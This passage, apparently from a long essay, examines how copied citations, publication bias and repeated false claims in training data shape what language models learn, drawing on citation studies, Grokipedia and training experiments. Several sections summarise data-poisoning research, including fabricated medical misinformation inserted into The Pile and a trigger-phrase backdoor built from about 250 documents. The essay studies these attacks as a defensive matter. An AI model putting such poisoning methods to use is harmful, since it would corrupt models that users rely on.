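He then identified the ten most authoritative papers, using a method similar to how search engines rank web pages. All ten supported the claim, but only four contained data about patients' muscles. Those four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, though a typical biopsy contains thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this experimental work, and the six critical papers received 6%. Prestige can't fully explain the gap, because two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as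 the four supportive ones.

Greenberg identified several ways in which citation had strengthened the belief without adding evidence:

- Authors ignored critical data, which he calls citation bias.
- Reviews and other papers with no data of their own cited one another in support, which he calls amplification. Chains of citations in this literature nearly all ran through a few reviews, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by one research group.
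- Authors changed what they cited. One paper had found none of the relevant protein in three of five patients, and three later papers cited it as confirmation. Others cited a hypothesis as though it were a finding.

Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553. Only 28 chains supported the critical view. A single citation to a well-connected paper can create hundreds of new chains, so these totals are much weaker evidence of bias than the split of 94% to 6%.

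Greenberg did not test the claim experimentally. But when he simulated a literature in which authors also cited the critical data, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too, and the field looked evenly divided. He suggests that the belief may be an information cascade, and one that didn't prove fragile. None of the review articles mentioned the critical data, so many authors may never have known there was anything to reconsider. He also obtained nine successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health that relied on the belief, and found citation bias or invented support in eight.

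Governments and international bodies repeat figures in a similar way. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,693 documents, including reports from the United Nations and the World Bank, to trace the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these numbers contained original data. About 80% of the citation chains for the crop figure, and 60% of those for the water figure, ended in a document that had no data or did not include the number. At least six citations for the 40% figure point to a UN report that does not contain it.

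The most cited source, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, had irrigated grain figures for only about a quarter of the world's countries, with none in Europe or the Americas, and almost all of them were old values carried forward or otherwise filled in. When Puy and colleagues calculated irrigation's share themselves from many datasets and models, it ranged from 18% to 50% for wheat and maize, and from 45% to 90% for water withdrawals. Both famous figures fall inside these ranges. So copying had mainly hidden how uncertain the numbers were, and a model that learned "70%" from thousands of documents would be overconfident but not necessarily wrong.

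The review *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in studies of surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. The researchers mapped 51 follow-up studies and the colorectal cancer papers they cited. An article that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations, while the other papers cited each other heavily. Researchers are more likely to map the citations behind a belief they already doubt, so these citation maps can't establish how common the pattern is.

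### When nobody copies and the literature is still wrong

Agreement can mislead even if every experiment is independent. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models mathematically how a scientific claim becomes an accepted fact. Researchers test the claim repeatedly, and each published result raises or lowers readers' belief until they are confident enough to accept the claim or drop it. But researchers and journals prefer positive results, and many negative ones go unpublished.

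Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a test of a false claim wrongly supports it. Let $\rho_1$ be the chance that a positive result reaches print, and $\rho_0$ the same chance for a negative result. Among published tests of a false claim, the share that support it is

$$\omega_F = \frac{\alpha\rho_1}{\alpha\rho_1 + (1-\alpha)\rho_0}$$

If researchers run 1,000 tests of a false claim with $\alpha = 0.05$, about 50 will support it by accident and 950 will not. If journals publish all the positive results and one in twenty of the negative ones, readers will see about 50 papers in favour and 48 against.

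Readers who don't know about the unpublished negative results will take an even split between positive and negative papers as evidence for the false claim. Suppose a test detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.8/0.05), while a negative result is only 4.75 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (0.95/0.2). One paper on each side therefore multiplies these readers' odds in favour of the false claim by about 3.4. As more papers appear, they become more confident in it. With these error rates, their confidence falls only if journals publish at least about a tenth of the negative results.

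Evidence suggests that some fields are close to that point. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 positive studies, 37 were published as positive. Of the 24 negative studies, three were published as negative and five were published with their results recast as positive.

Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a claim doesn't solve this problem, and in some versions of the model it makes the problem worse, because the extra evidence comes from the same skewed set of published results. Dubious statistical practices that raise the actual rate of false positives also make it much worse. But true claims almost always gain acceptance in the model, so acceptance is still evidence that a claim is true, though weaker than it seems. The problem shrinks if journals become more willing to publish negative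 results once a claim is popular and contradicting it is newsworthy. Nissen and colleagues point to signs of this in evolutionary ecology.

This is a theoretical model, and the readers in it are rather naive because they never correct for unpublished studies. But a language model also learns from published papers, and its training loss doesn't correct for the unpublished ones either. Counting independent sources wouldn't help, because the experiments were independent.

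### An invented name for the coati

Wikipedia requires its editors to cite published sources, which usually improves its articles. This requirement can also lead to circular sourcing, in which a claim appears confirmed because sources cite each other or one common origin. Eric Randall described an example in The New Yorker in 2014. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up as a joke. British newspapers, including The Independent and the Daily Mail, later used the name, as did a book from the University of Chicago Press. Wikipedia's article could then cite a newspaper for the name.

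By then an encyclopedia, several newspapers and an academic publisher all agreed, but the only source behind them was one student. A nickname is unusual because it becomes real if enough people use it. An invented date or death toll can spread the same way but remains false however many sources repeat it.

### The Washington Post and the origin of COVID-19

In a headline on 17 February 2020, The Washington Post accused Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, of repeating a "conspiracy theory" about the coronavirus that was "already debunked". The New York Times called the same idea a "fringe theory" in a headline. Cotton had pointed out that Wuhan, where the first known cases appeared, has a laboratory that studies dangerous infectious diseases. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Corrects 15-Month-Old Headline Falsely Calling Wuhan Lab Theory 'Debunked'*, he also said that there was no evidence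 the disease had started there but that someone needed to ask whether it had.

The Post corrected the article on 28 May 2021. According to the correction notice, printed in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2021), the Post removed "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" because "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus". The revised headline, reproduced in Hot Air's *Yeah, sorry we called the lab leak a debunked 'conspiracy theory'* (2021), used the phrase "fringe theory that scientists have disputed" instead. A crawler that visited the page in the fifteen months before the correction would have saved the original wording.

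Part of the trouble seems to have been confusion between the claim that the virus was engineered and the claim that it came from a laboratory accident. Scientists had studied its genome for signs of engineering, but that work can't rule out an accident with a natural virus. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers chemical biologist whom the Post quoted, later told an interviewer that the article had used his comments on the genome but left out those on a laboratory accident. His complaint appeared in The Federalist, a conservative outlet with an obvious interest in embarrassing the Post, though it quotes him directly. If he is right, the Post used the part of a source that fitted and left out the rest, much as Greenberg found in the myositis papers.

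It is less clear that newspapers copied one another. Reporters at different papers may have called the same few virologists or distrusted the same senator. Either would produce shared errors, and so a high value of $r$, without any copying.

The correction also didn't establish that the virus came from a laboratory. In June 2025, after three years of work, a World Health Organization (WHO) expert group concluded that the available evidence favours a spread from animals to people. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study pandemic origins mostly agree, and that some call the evidence overwhelming. The earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, and genetic material from the virus and from susceptible wild animals turned up in the same part of the market. But nobody has found an infected animal from there. The WHO group said that China had not supplied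 much of the information needed to assess a laboratory accident, and that the origin would remain undetermined without more data.

American institutions disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The CIA said in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely, but it had low confidence in that judgment and considered both explanations plausible, according to CBS News. Hart (2026), in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes an intelligence memo from the same month. According to the memo, the FBI and the Department of Energy agreed with the CIA, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still thought an animal source more likely. The White House website presents a laboratory leak as the true origin.

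Counting the institutions on each side is a poor way to settle the origin of COVID-19. The Department of Energy told the National Intelligence Council that it relied on other agencies to collect intelligence on the question, so its view is not fully independent of theirs. Scientific papers on the market also overlap in authorship. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, worked on the two 2022 studies in *Science* and the 2024 study in *Cell* that NPR describes. The papers use different kinds of evidence, which matters a lot, but the teams behind them are connected. A model that said the laboratory theory was either debunked or proven would be wrong today.

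### From distrusting agreement to distrusting authority

Cases like this have led some people to conclude that a claim's official standing should count against it. Josh Levs, a former CNN fact-checker, takes a fairly moderate position. He argues in The Contrarian's *How the Media is Helping AI Spread Lies* that chatbots present a news organisation's claims as plain facts, so readers lose the reminder that one outlet made the claim and might be wrong. He doesn't measure how often this happens. He proposes that libraries check material, document its sources and make the records available to AI systems, which would mean relying on a different set of institutions.

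In November 2025 Brian Roemmele, an American technology commentator, proposed a formula on X that would add a penalty to the training loss for text that comes from an authoritative source but is hard to trace to original evidence. He prefers older primary material, such as laboratory notebooks and patents.

The part about tracing evidence is sensible. Greenberg and Puy's team found many citation chains that led to no data, and a score that marked these down would be useful. However, the formula has a technical problem. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which don't affect who published a document or how well it cites its sources. If a penalty depends only on these things, adding it to the loss doesn't change what the model learns. A developer would have to use the scores to decide how often the model sees each document.

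There is also no good reason to penalise a source separately for being official. A coroner's report on the fire is official, but it names its witnesses and attaches their statements. An old, unofficial laboratory notebook may be the only record of an experiment that nobody could repeat.

In June 2025 Elon Musk wrote on X that his company xAI would use its chatbot, Grok, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then train on the result. He had already called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, and Musk said its goal was the whole truth.

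For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. Of these, 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some of the others were copies too. For example, an article on an Indian power station has no notice but repeats Wikipedia's typing error, "Commissioned on 1996". Yet Grokipedia cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, or about once in every 100,000 citations. To a developer who put both encyclopedias in a corpus and checked only their citations, they would look like two separate sources.

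The articles that differ more from Wikipedia tend to have worse sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two sites using a list kept by Wikipedia's editors, which rates publications as reliable, unreliable or bad enough to blacklist. They also used the combined expert ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, that Lin and colleagues published in 2023.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
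| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for topics where Grokipedia has no Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites that experts rate 0.6 or higher | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, tiny numbers for an encyclopedia of its size, while Wikipedia cited neither. Wikipedia's better score on its own editors' list is not very surprising, and Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia company. The expert ratings are a fairer test, and they also favour Wikipedia, but by a smaller margin. Musk would presumably reply that the experts share the bias he is trying to escape, which is possible but would not justify citing Stormfront.

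Whether Grokipedia uses more scholarship than Wikipedia depends on the measure. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among the hundred that Grokipedia cites most, and two among Wikipedia's top hundred. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that, in the average article, academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's in every subject area. The share was 14% in history and society, against 36% for Wikipedia, and 25% in science and technology, against 35%. Both findings can be right, since the top hundred sites supply only about a quarter of Grokipedia's citations, and counting sites ignores how often articles cite each one. The per-article share is probably the better guide to what supports a typical article.

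*Epistemic Substitution* also reports that government and official sources make up 17% of Grokipedia's citations in history and society, compared with 9% of Wikipedia's. So in this area, the encyclopedia Musk launched against established media relied more on governments than Wikipedia did. These figures describe Grokipedia soon after its launch, and xAI can change the site at any time.

Rewriting the whole corpus would create a more basic problem by putting every article through the same AI system. Forty newspapers that copy an agency still have forty editors, any of whom might call the fire brigade to check the story. If one system rewrote all forty articles, a mistake in its judgment could appear in every one, and $r$ would move closer to 1. The system might also add errors of its own. Musk's plan would then produce the kind of agreement that critics of institutions complain about.

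### What discounting authority leaves behind

Discounting copies corrects the odds but adds no evidence. In the example of the locked fire exits, someone who recognises that forty articles are one report correctly lowers the odds from an absurdly high figure to 0.4 to 1. Only another witness can raise them again. No new information would justify lowering them further just because the source is an agency.

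Penalizing institutional sources also increases the share of everything else, because the shares of a training mixture must add up to 100%. If institutional sources supply 20% of a corpus and a developer halves their weight, their share falls to about 11% and the rest rises from 80% to about 89%. Nobody checked most of that other text, and it isn't reliably independent either. Many blogs repeat the news, and the Pravda network showed how easily one operator can produce millions of pages of apparent agreement.

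Less careful witnesses can still provide useful evidence. Suppose a neighbour's post about the locked exits is only one and a half times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false, compared with four times for an agency report. Starting from the original odds of 1 to 10, the agency report alone would raise them to 0.4 to 1. Three independent neighbours would raise them to about 0.34 to 1, and four to about 0.5 to 1. This calculation assumes that each neighbour saw the doors in person. If three of them read about the doors in the newspaper, their posts add no evidence beyond the newspaper's report.

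The stronger version of this view would therefore discount repetition, whether by newspapers or bloggers, without discounting sources for being authoritative. It would give the agency's report full weight, treat the other thirty-nine articles as little more than copies, and keep the accounts of neighbours who were there. This requires working out who copied whom. Algorithms for detecting copying exist, but they need more information than most corpora retain.

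## The case that training favours true claims, and how far repetition can override it

Developers wouldn't need to work out who copied whom if training already favoured true claims over false ones. One reason to expect this is that people make different mistakes. Suppose forty reporters each go to the scene of the factory fire, which killed two people. Most write "two", and the rest write "one", "three", "five" or "twelve", so no wrong number appears often enough to compete with the right one.

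True statements are also consistent with one another. If two people died, other pages will probably name two victims and report two funerals. A model that has learned "two" should predict those pages slightly better than one that has learned "twelve", and training rewards better prediction.

Researchers often put this argument in terms of compression. A computer can store a word that a model predicted with probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so lowering the training loss amounts to finding a shorter way to store the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 multiplication problems with right answers and the same 10,000 with wrong ones, and each wrong answer is one of 16 equally likely mistakes. The rules of multiplication reproduce all the right answers. The mistakes follow no rule, so storing each one takes another 4 bits ($\log_2 16 = 4$), or 40,000 bits altogether. A model with limited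 capacity should therefore learn to multiply and not learn most of the mistakes.

Neural networks can cope with a lot of scattered error. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, and for every correctly labelled image they added 100 with random labels. The networks still read more than 90% of new digits correctly. Each of the ten digits received roughly ten of the random labels, and the correct label brought the right digit's total to about eleven, so it was still the most common. If all 100 false labels had been the same digit, the networks would presumably have learned that digit instead.

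So a model can favour a true answer just because the false ones differ from each other. This gives no protection against a false answer that many documents share. Protecting against that would require training to give a true statement more weight than an equally common false one.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours true claims. He generated 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and included each in the corpus twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. He then trained small models from scratch on this corpus.

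In one corpus, the errors were random, so a solution that should end in $2x + 15$ might end in $2x + 11$. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$. In both corpora, right and wrong solutions were equally common and looked alike.

Earlier studies usually compared the right answer with a single wrong one and counted how often the model gave the right one a higher probability. This test is biased when a wrong answer can take many forms. For example, if a model has learned only that half the solutions are wrong and that a problem has 12 equally common mistakes, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each mistake about 0.04. The right answer is then more probable than any single mistake, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus.

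Krestnikov's measure adds up all the wrong answers that his error generator could have produced for a problem:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduces frequencies now scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take. A score above 50% is a sign that the model gives correct answers more weight than their frequency justifies.

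| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: comparisons the right answer wins | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: share against all possible errors | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

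With random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, 9 points above the baseline. The usual pairwise test overstated the effect about fourfold, scoring more than 37 points above its own baseline of 50%. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution but not both, assigned the correct answer 59.4%. With that corpus, the effect already appeared at 12 million parameters.

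Smaller models spread some probability over answers that never occurred in training, and the measure counts these as false, so their very low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained 3.5-million-parameter models on related problems with no false rule, their share was 64.1% instead of nearly 100%.

The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any size. The shares of 43.5% to 48.8% were below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. When the right and wrong solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

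The share rose above 50% even for random errors, for reasons that aren't obvious. A model minimises its loss on this corpus by giving the correct solution exactly half the probability, so the loss doesn't directly reward going higher. The extra 9 points presumably come from how networks learn, perhaps because they pick up a general rule sooner than thousands of exceptions. Krestnikov also acknowledges that he can't fully rule out a bias in the measure for models trained on contradictory text.

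### Two experiments that did not support compression

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression, and he designed two experiments to test it. The current version of the paper withdraws both as evidence.

In one experiment, he gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. If compression mattered, an extra rule should put the false answers at a disadvantage, because a model would have to store which rule applied where. When he went from one false rule to two, the right answer's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Its success in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, which looked like confirmation, but the second rule had only divided the false answers between two forms.

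The other experiment used a single false rule of varying complexity. The rule added an error to a multiplication, and the size of the error came from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A longer table takes more room to store, so if the compression argument is right, the correct answer's share should rise with the table's length. At 86 million parameters, the share did rise, from 55.6% to 71.8%, when the correct answer was compared with only the false answer in the corpus. It fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when the comparison included all the answers the table could have produced. Models that hadn't learned the table had spread their false answers over its entries, which raised the correct answer's share in the first comparison.

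The simplest version of this rule is an exception to the main finding. Although it is a single consistent falsehood, the correct answer got more than half the probability at every size. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

He also trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and the results from the tiny models mostly held up. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against one false rule. The share fell to about 44% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus gave, so that a model could learn to predict the error. This resembles a publisher whose errors follow a pattern, such as a state newspaper that always understates its own army's losses. However, the correct answer still had more probability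 than the particular wrong answer in the corpus (65% of the two combined, at 474 million parameters), and the low share may only mean that the models' arithmetic predictions were less certain.

### How much a majority matters

Experiments with unequal numbers of right and wrong answers are more relevant to copying, and they show that scattered errors can outnumber correct answers yet do fairly little damage. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on four different random errors for each correct solution. Correct solutions made up a fifth of the corpus but received 36.1% of the probability. In pairwise comparisons, the correct answer beat a wrong one 76% of the time.

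A consistent false rule needs a much smaller majority to override the true one. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, models with 3.5 million parameters assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in 72% of problems. When 80% followed it, the figure was 90%. These comparisons are fair because each problem has only one false answer. The smallest models don't follow frequency perfectly, since a perfect predictor would favour the majority answer every time.

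An error that forty newspapers copied from a news agency is like the false rule because every copy contains the same wrong answer. Since the errors aren't scattered, training would not discount them, and the model should usually learn the more common answer.

But a copied death toll is a single wrong fact, while Krestnikov's false rules applied to thousands of problems. Reports about the victims and their funerals may contradict the wrong toll, whereas only the correct solutions in his main corpora contradicted the false rule. When he added tasks that checked one result against another, models gave the correct answer more probability than the consistent false one in 60% to 71% of comparisons, up from about half. This supports the idea that true statements reinforce one another, though he did not measure the share in this experiment and draws no conclusion from it.

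The experiment closest to ordinary prose used 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In half the training text, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so training again did not favour true claims over consistent false ones.

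These results don't establish how a frontier model would treat a false news report. The models tested are tiny by current standards, and mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for a theory about truth and rules. The right answer to a mathematical problem follows from the problem itself, whereas the death toll of a factory fire can't be calculated from the factory's name. Even the modest advantage that true claims had over random errors might therefore be smaller for news.

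### Teaching trained models false facts

Commercial developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how false statements affect a model that has already learned the right answers. They used four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible false alternative. In the false versions, for example, the fastest animal was the tiger instead of the cheetah, and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They wrote each version in several styles, including news, encyclopedia, academic and forum text. Then they trained the models further on these statements, varying the proportion that were false.

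| False statements in the new training text | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of more than 55% for all doses of 50% or more, but the detailed results report it only for 90% and 100%. In those results, a 50% dose, an even mixture of true and false statements, led to the false answer less than a third of the time.

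Another quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version, and this proportion changed little as the false statements increased. So the models mostly switched from the right answer to the wrong one rather than becoming much more uncertain. The switch was often quite sudden, after a long period with no visible change. With only false statements, the change became visible after about a thousand training steps.

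Churina and colleagues found larger shifts in the models' answers for concrete, familiar facts than for specialised ones or those tied to a particular date. The false statements were in English, but the researchers also asked the questions in Russian. Correct answers became rarer in Russian too, but the models more often gave an unclear answer instead of the false one. Early in the training, models could justify their new answers, for example by claiming that helium has four protons.

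These results are good evidence that repetition can override a fact a model had already learned. They are less informative about how much repetition this takes in practice, because the new corpus contained only statements about these facts. A real update would mix a false claim with billions of words on other subjects, which might weaken the claim's effect or make little difference.

The true facts in this experiment had also appeared many times in the models' original pretraining data, which gave them an advantage that facts about a new event lack. In the fire example, "twelve" appeared first, so a model updated on that day's news would learn the wrong number before anyone published the right one.

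### Two thousand articles about vaccines

Daniel Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested how false text in a large, ordinary corpus affects models trained on it. They used The Pile, a public corpus that includes biomedical papers from PubMed. They had an AI system write 150,000 medical articles containing misinformation, which took 24 hours, and trained models on versions of the corpus in which some of this text replaced the original.

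The smallest share of false text the researchers tested was 0.001% of the training tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot's *Medical misinformation AI training data poses significant risks* reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% level. In tests with larger shares, the models also produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the false articles had not targeted.

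The 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise of 4.8 percentage points. If both percentages describe the same answers, a relative increase would mean that a clean model was already wrong nearly 7% of the time and that the false articles added about a third of a percentage point. A rise of 4.8 percentage points would mean that wrong answers roughly tripled.

The figure of 0.001% can also make the false articles seem more outnumbered than they were, because it is their share of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. If genuine text about vaccines made up 0.01% of the corpus, one million false tokens would be about a tenth of the training text on the subject. A false claim competes mainly with other text on the same subject, so it may need very few copies where there is little accurate coverage.

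The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the amount of false text must grow in proportion to the corpus. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that another kind of attack doesn't require more documents as the corpus grows. About 250 documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. But the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else, so no accurate documents counteracted the attack. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 articles could change a model's answer about vaccines.

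The models that Alber and colleagues corrupted scored as well as clean ones on the public medical benchmarks that developers routinely use. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) considers it the most worrying part of the study that the damage is so hard to detect. A benchmark covers only the questions its makers thought to include, so a model can score well and still give dangerous advice on a narrow subject. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* recommends checking what models write against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This could catch errors that contradict the database, but somebody has to keep the database correct.

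The study is strong evidence that a mostly accurate corpus can still be unsafe. PubMed papers were in the same corpus as the false articles and did not cancel out their effect. Because the researchers wrote the misinformation deliberately, the study can't show how much harm honest errors do. It also can't show whether a similar number of accurate articles would have repaired the damage.

### Popular misconceptions

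People repeat some false claims without any deliberate campaign to spread them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that people often answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. It defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the text a model was trained on. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

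The best model in the study, the largest GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model about a sixtieth of its size. If training reliably favoured truth, the larger models should have been more truthful, because they learn their corpus better.

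The test exaggerates the problem in some ways. Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. "I have no comment" also counted as truthful, so a small model could score well by saying little. The best model's answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time. The researchers noted that larger models were more informative, and that some wrong answers might come from odd wording rather than imitation.

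Later models did better, but training after pretraining seems to account for most of the improvement. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before it trained the model on human feedback, and much better afterwards. This is some evidence against the view that pretraining alone sorts true claims from false ones.

Developers now seldom publish TruthfulQA scores for frontier models, so it is hard to know how well current ones do. A high score would also be weaker evidence than it was in 2021, because the questions and answers have been online for five years and are probably in many corpora. The test can also fail to detect new damage to a model. When Churina and colleagues ran it on their corrupted models, along with a test of alignment with human preferences, the scores did not change significantly in six of eight conditions. Scores on HellaSwag,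 the common-sense test, did fall sharply, but a developer could not tell from that which facts had changed.

### Facts with few documents behind them

How reliably a model reproduces a true fact also depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training corpora. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Accuracy rose slowly with frequency, gaining about 30 percentage points from a thousandfold increase in relevant documents.

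Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human accuracy on a similar set of questions was highest for those with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the difference.

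The counts were rough. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They also counted only documents that mentioned the correct answer, not those that supported a wrong one, which is a more important limitation for disputed claims. Their results show that models are more likely to learn a true fact when more documents mention it, but not how large a majority of documents could contradict that fact before models stopped learning it.

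They also found that different corpora tend to contain the same facts in similar proportions. The rank correlations between the document counts in C4, The Pile and three other collections were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order. Researchers had assembled these corpora separately, but from much the same web. Adding another web corpus would therefore do little to improve coverage of a rarely mentioned fact. If copied errors follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown, a developer could not avoid them by switching corpora.

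Frontier models have become much better at storing rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could complete the original passage, or answer a question placed at the end of it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, which now looks far too pessimistic.

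Recalling facts is harder for models than storing them. Without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, the same frontier models could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of the facts when the researchers asked about them in different ways. The models stored popular facts only slightly more often than rare ones, but their recall of popular facts was often more than 25 percentage points higher. With reasoning, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of this research, also concludes that failures on rare knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

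Greater storage capacity weakens one part of the compression argument. A small model may have to leave out scattered errors for lack of room, but a model that can store almost every fact in a sample of Wikipedia can probably store many errors too. It might then store both "twelve" and "two" for the same fire, and give one or the other depending on how a question is worded. The small advantage for correct answers that Krestnikov found did not disappear in his larger models. But those models saw less than half of their training text, and he tested them on new problems, so they had little chance to memorise individual errors.

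### The ratio nobody has measured

No published study seems to have measured, in a large model, how many documents with the corrected version of a real news claim it takes to outweigh those with the error. The nearest evidence comes from *Layer of Truth*, which tested an even mixture of correct and false documents, but that test concerned facts the models had already learned, such as the capital of France.

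Researchers could measure it by choosing events absent from a model's training data and varying the numbers of erroneous and corrected reports they add to its pretraining corpus. They would also need to vary the order of the reports, because an error usually comes first, and to test both exact and reworded copies. Related reports, such as those about the funerals, could be included in only some versions of the corpus. The answer might not be a single number, since a model may learn to give some sources more weight than others, and an official correction notice may have a different effect from an ordinary article with the right figure.

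Training several large models from scratch for this purpose would be expensive, but a developer could add a few thousand invented reports to the training data of a model it already planned to train, at very little cost. Until someone does this, a developer who finds thirty-six copies of "twelve" and four of "two" in a corpus can only guess which number the trained model will give.

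## Whether models trust sources for their accuracy or their fame

A developer whose corpus has thirty-six copies of "twelve" and four of "two" would have less to worry about if the model learned more from more accurate newspapers. Human readers do something like this when they are slower to believe a newspaper they have caught in several mistakes. The training loss has no term for who wrote a document, but a model might still learn to give accurate sources more weight if knowing the source helps it predict other text.

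In this section, a model "trusts" one source more than another if it is more likely to give a claim as its answer when the claim is attributed to the first source, in training or in a prompt, than when it is attributed to the second.

### Two tags, one of them always wrong

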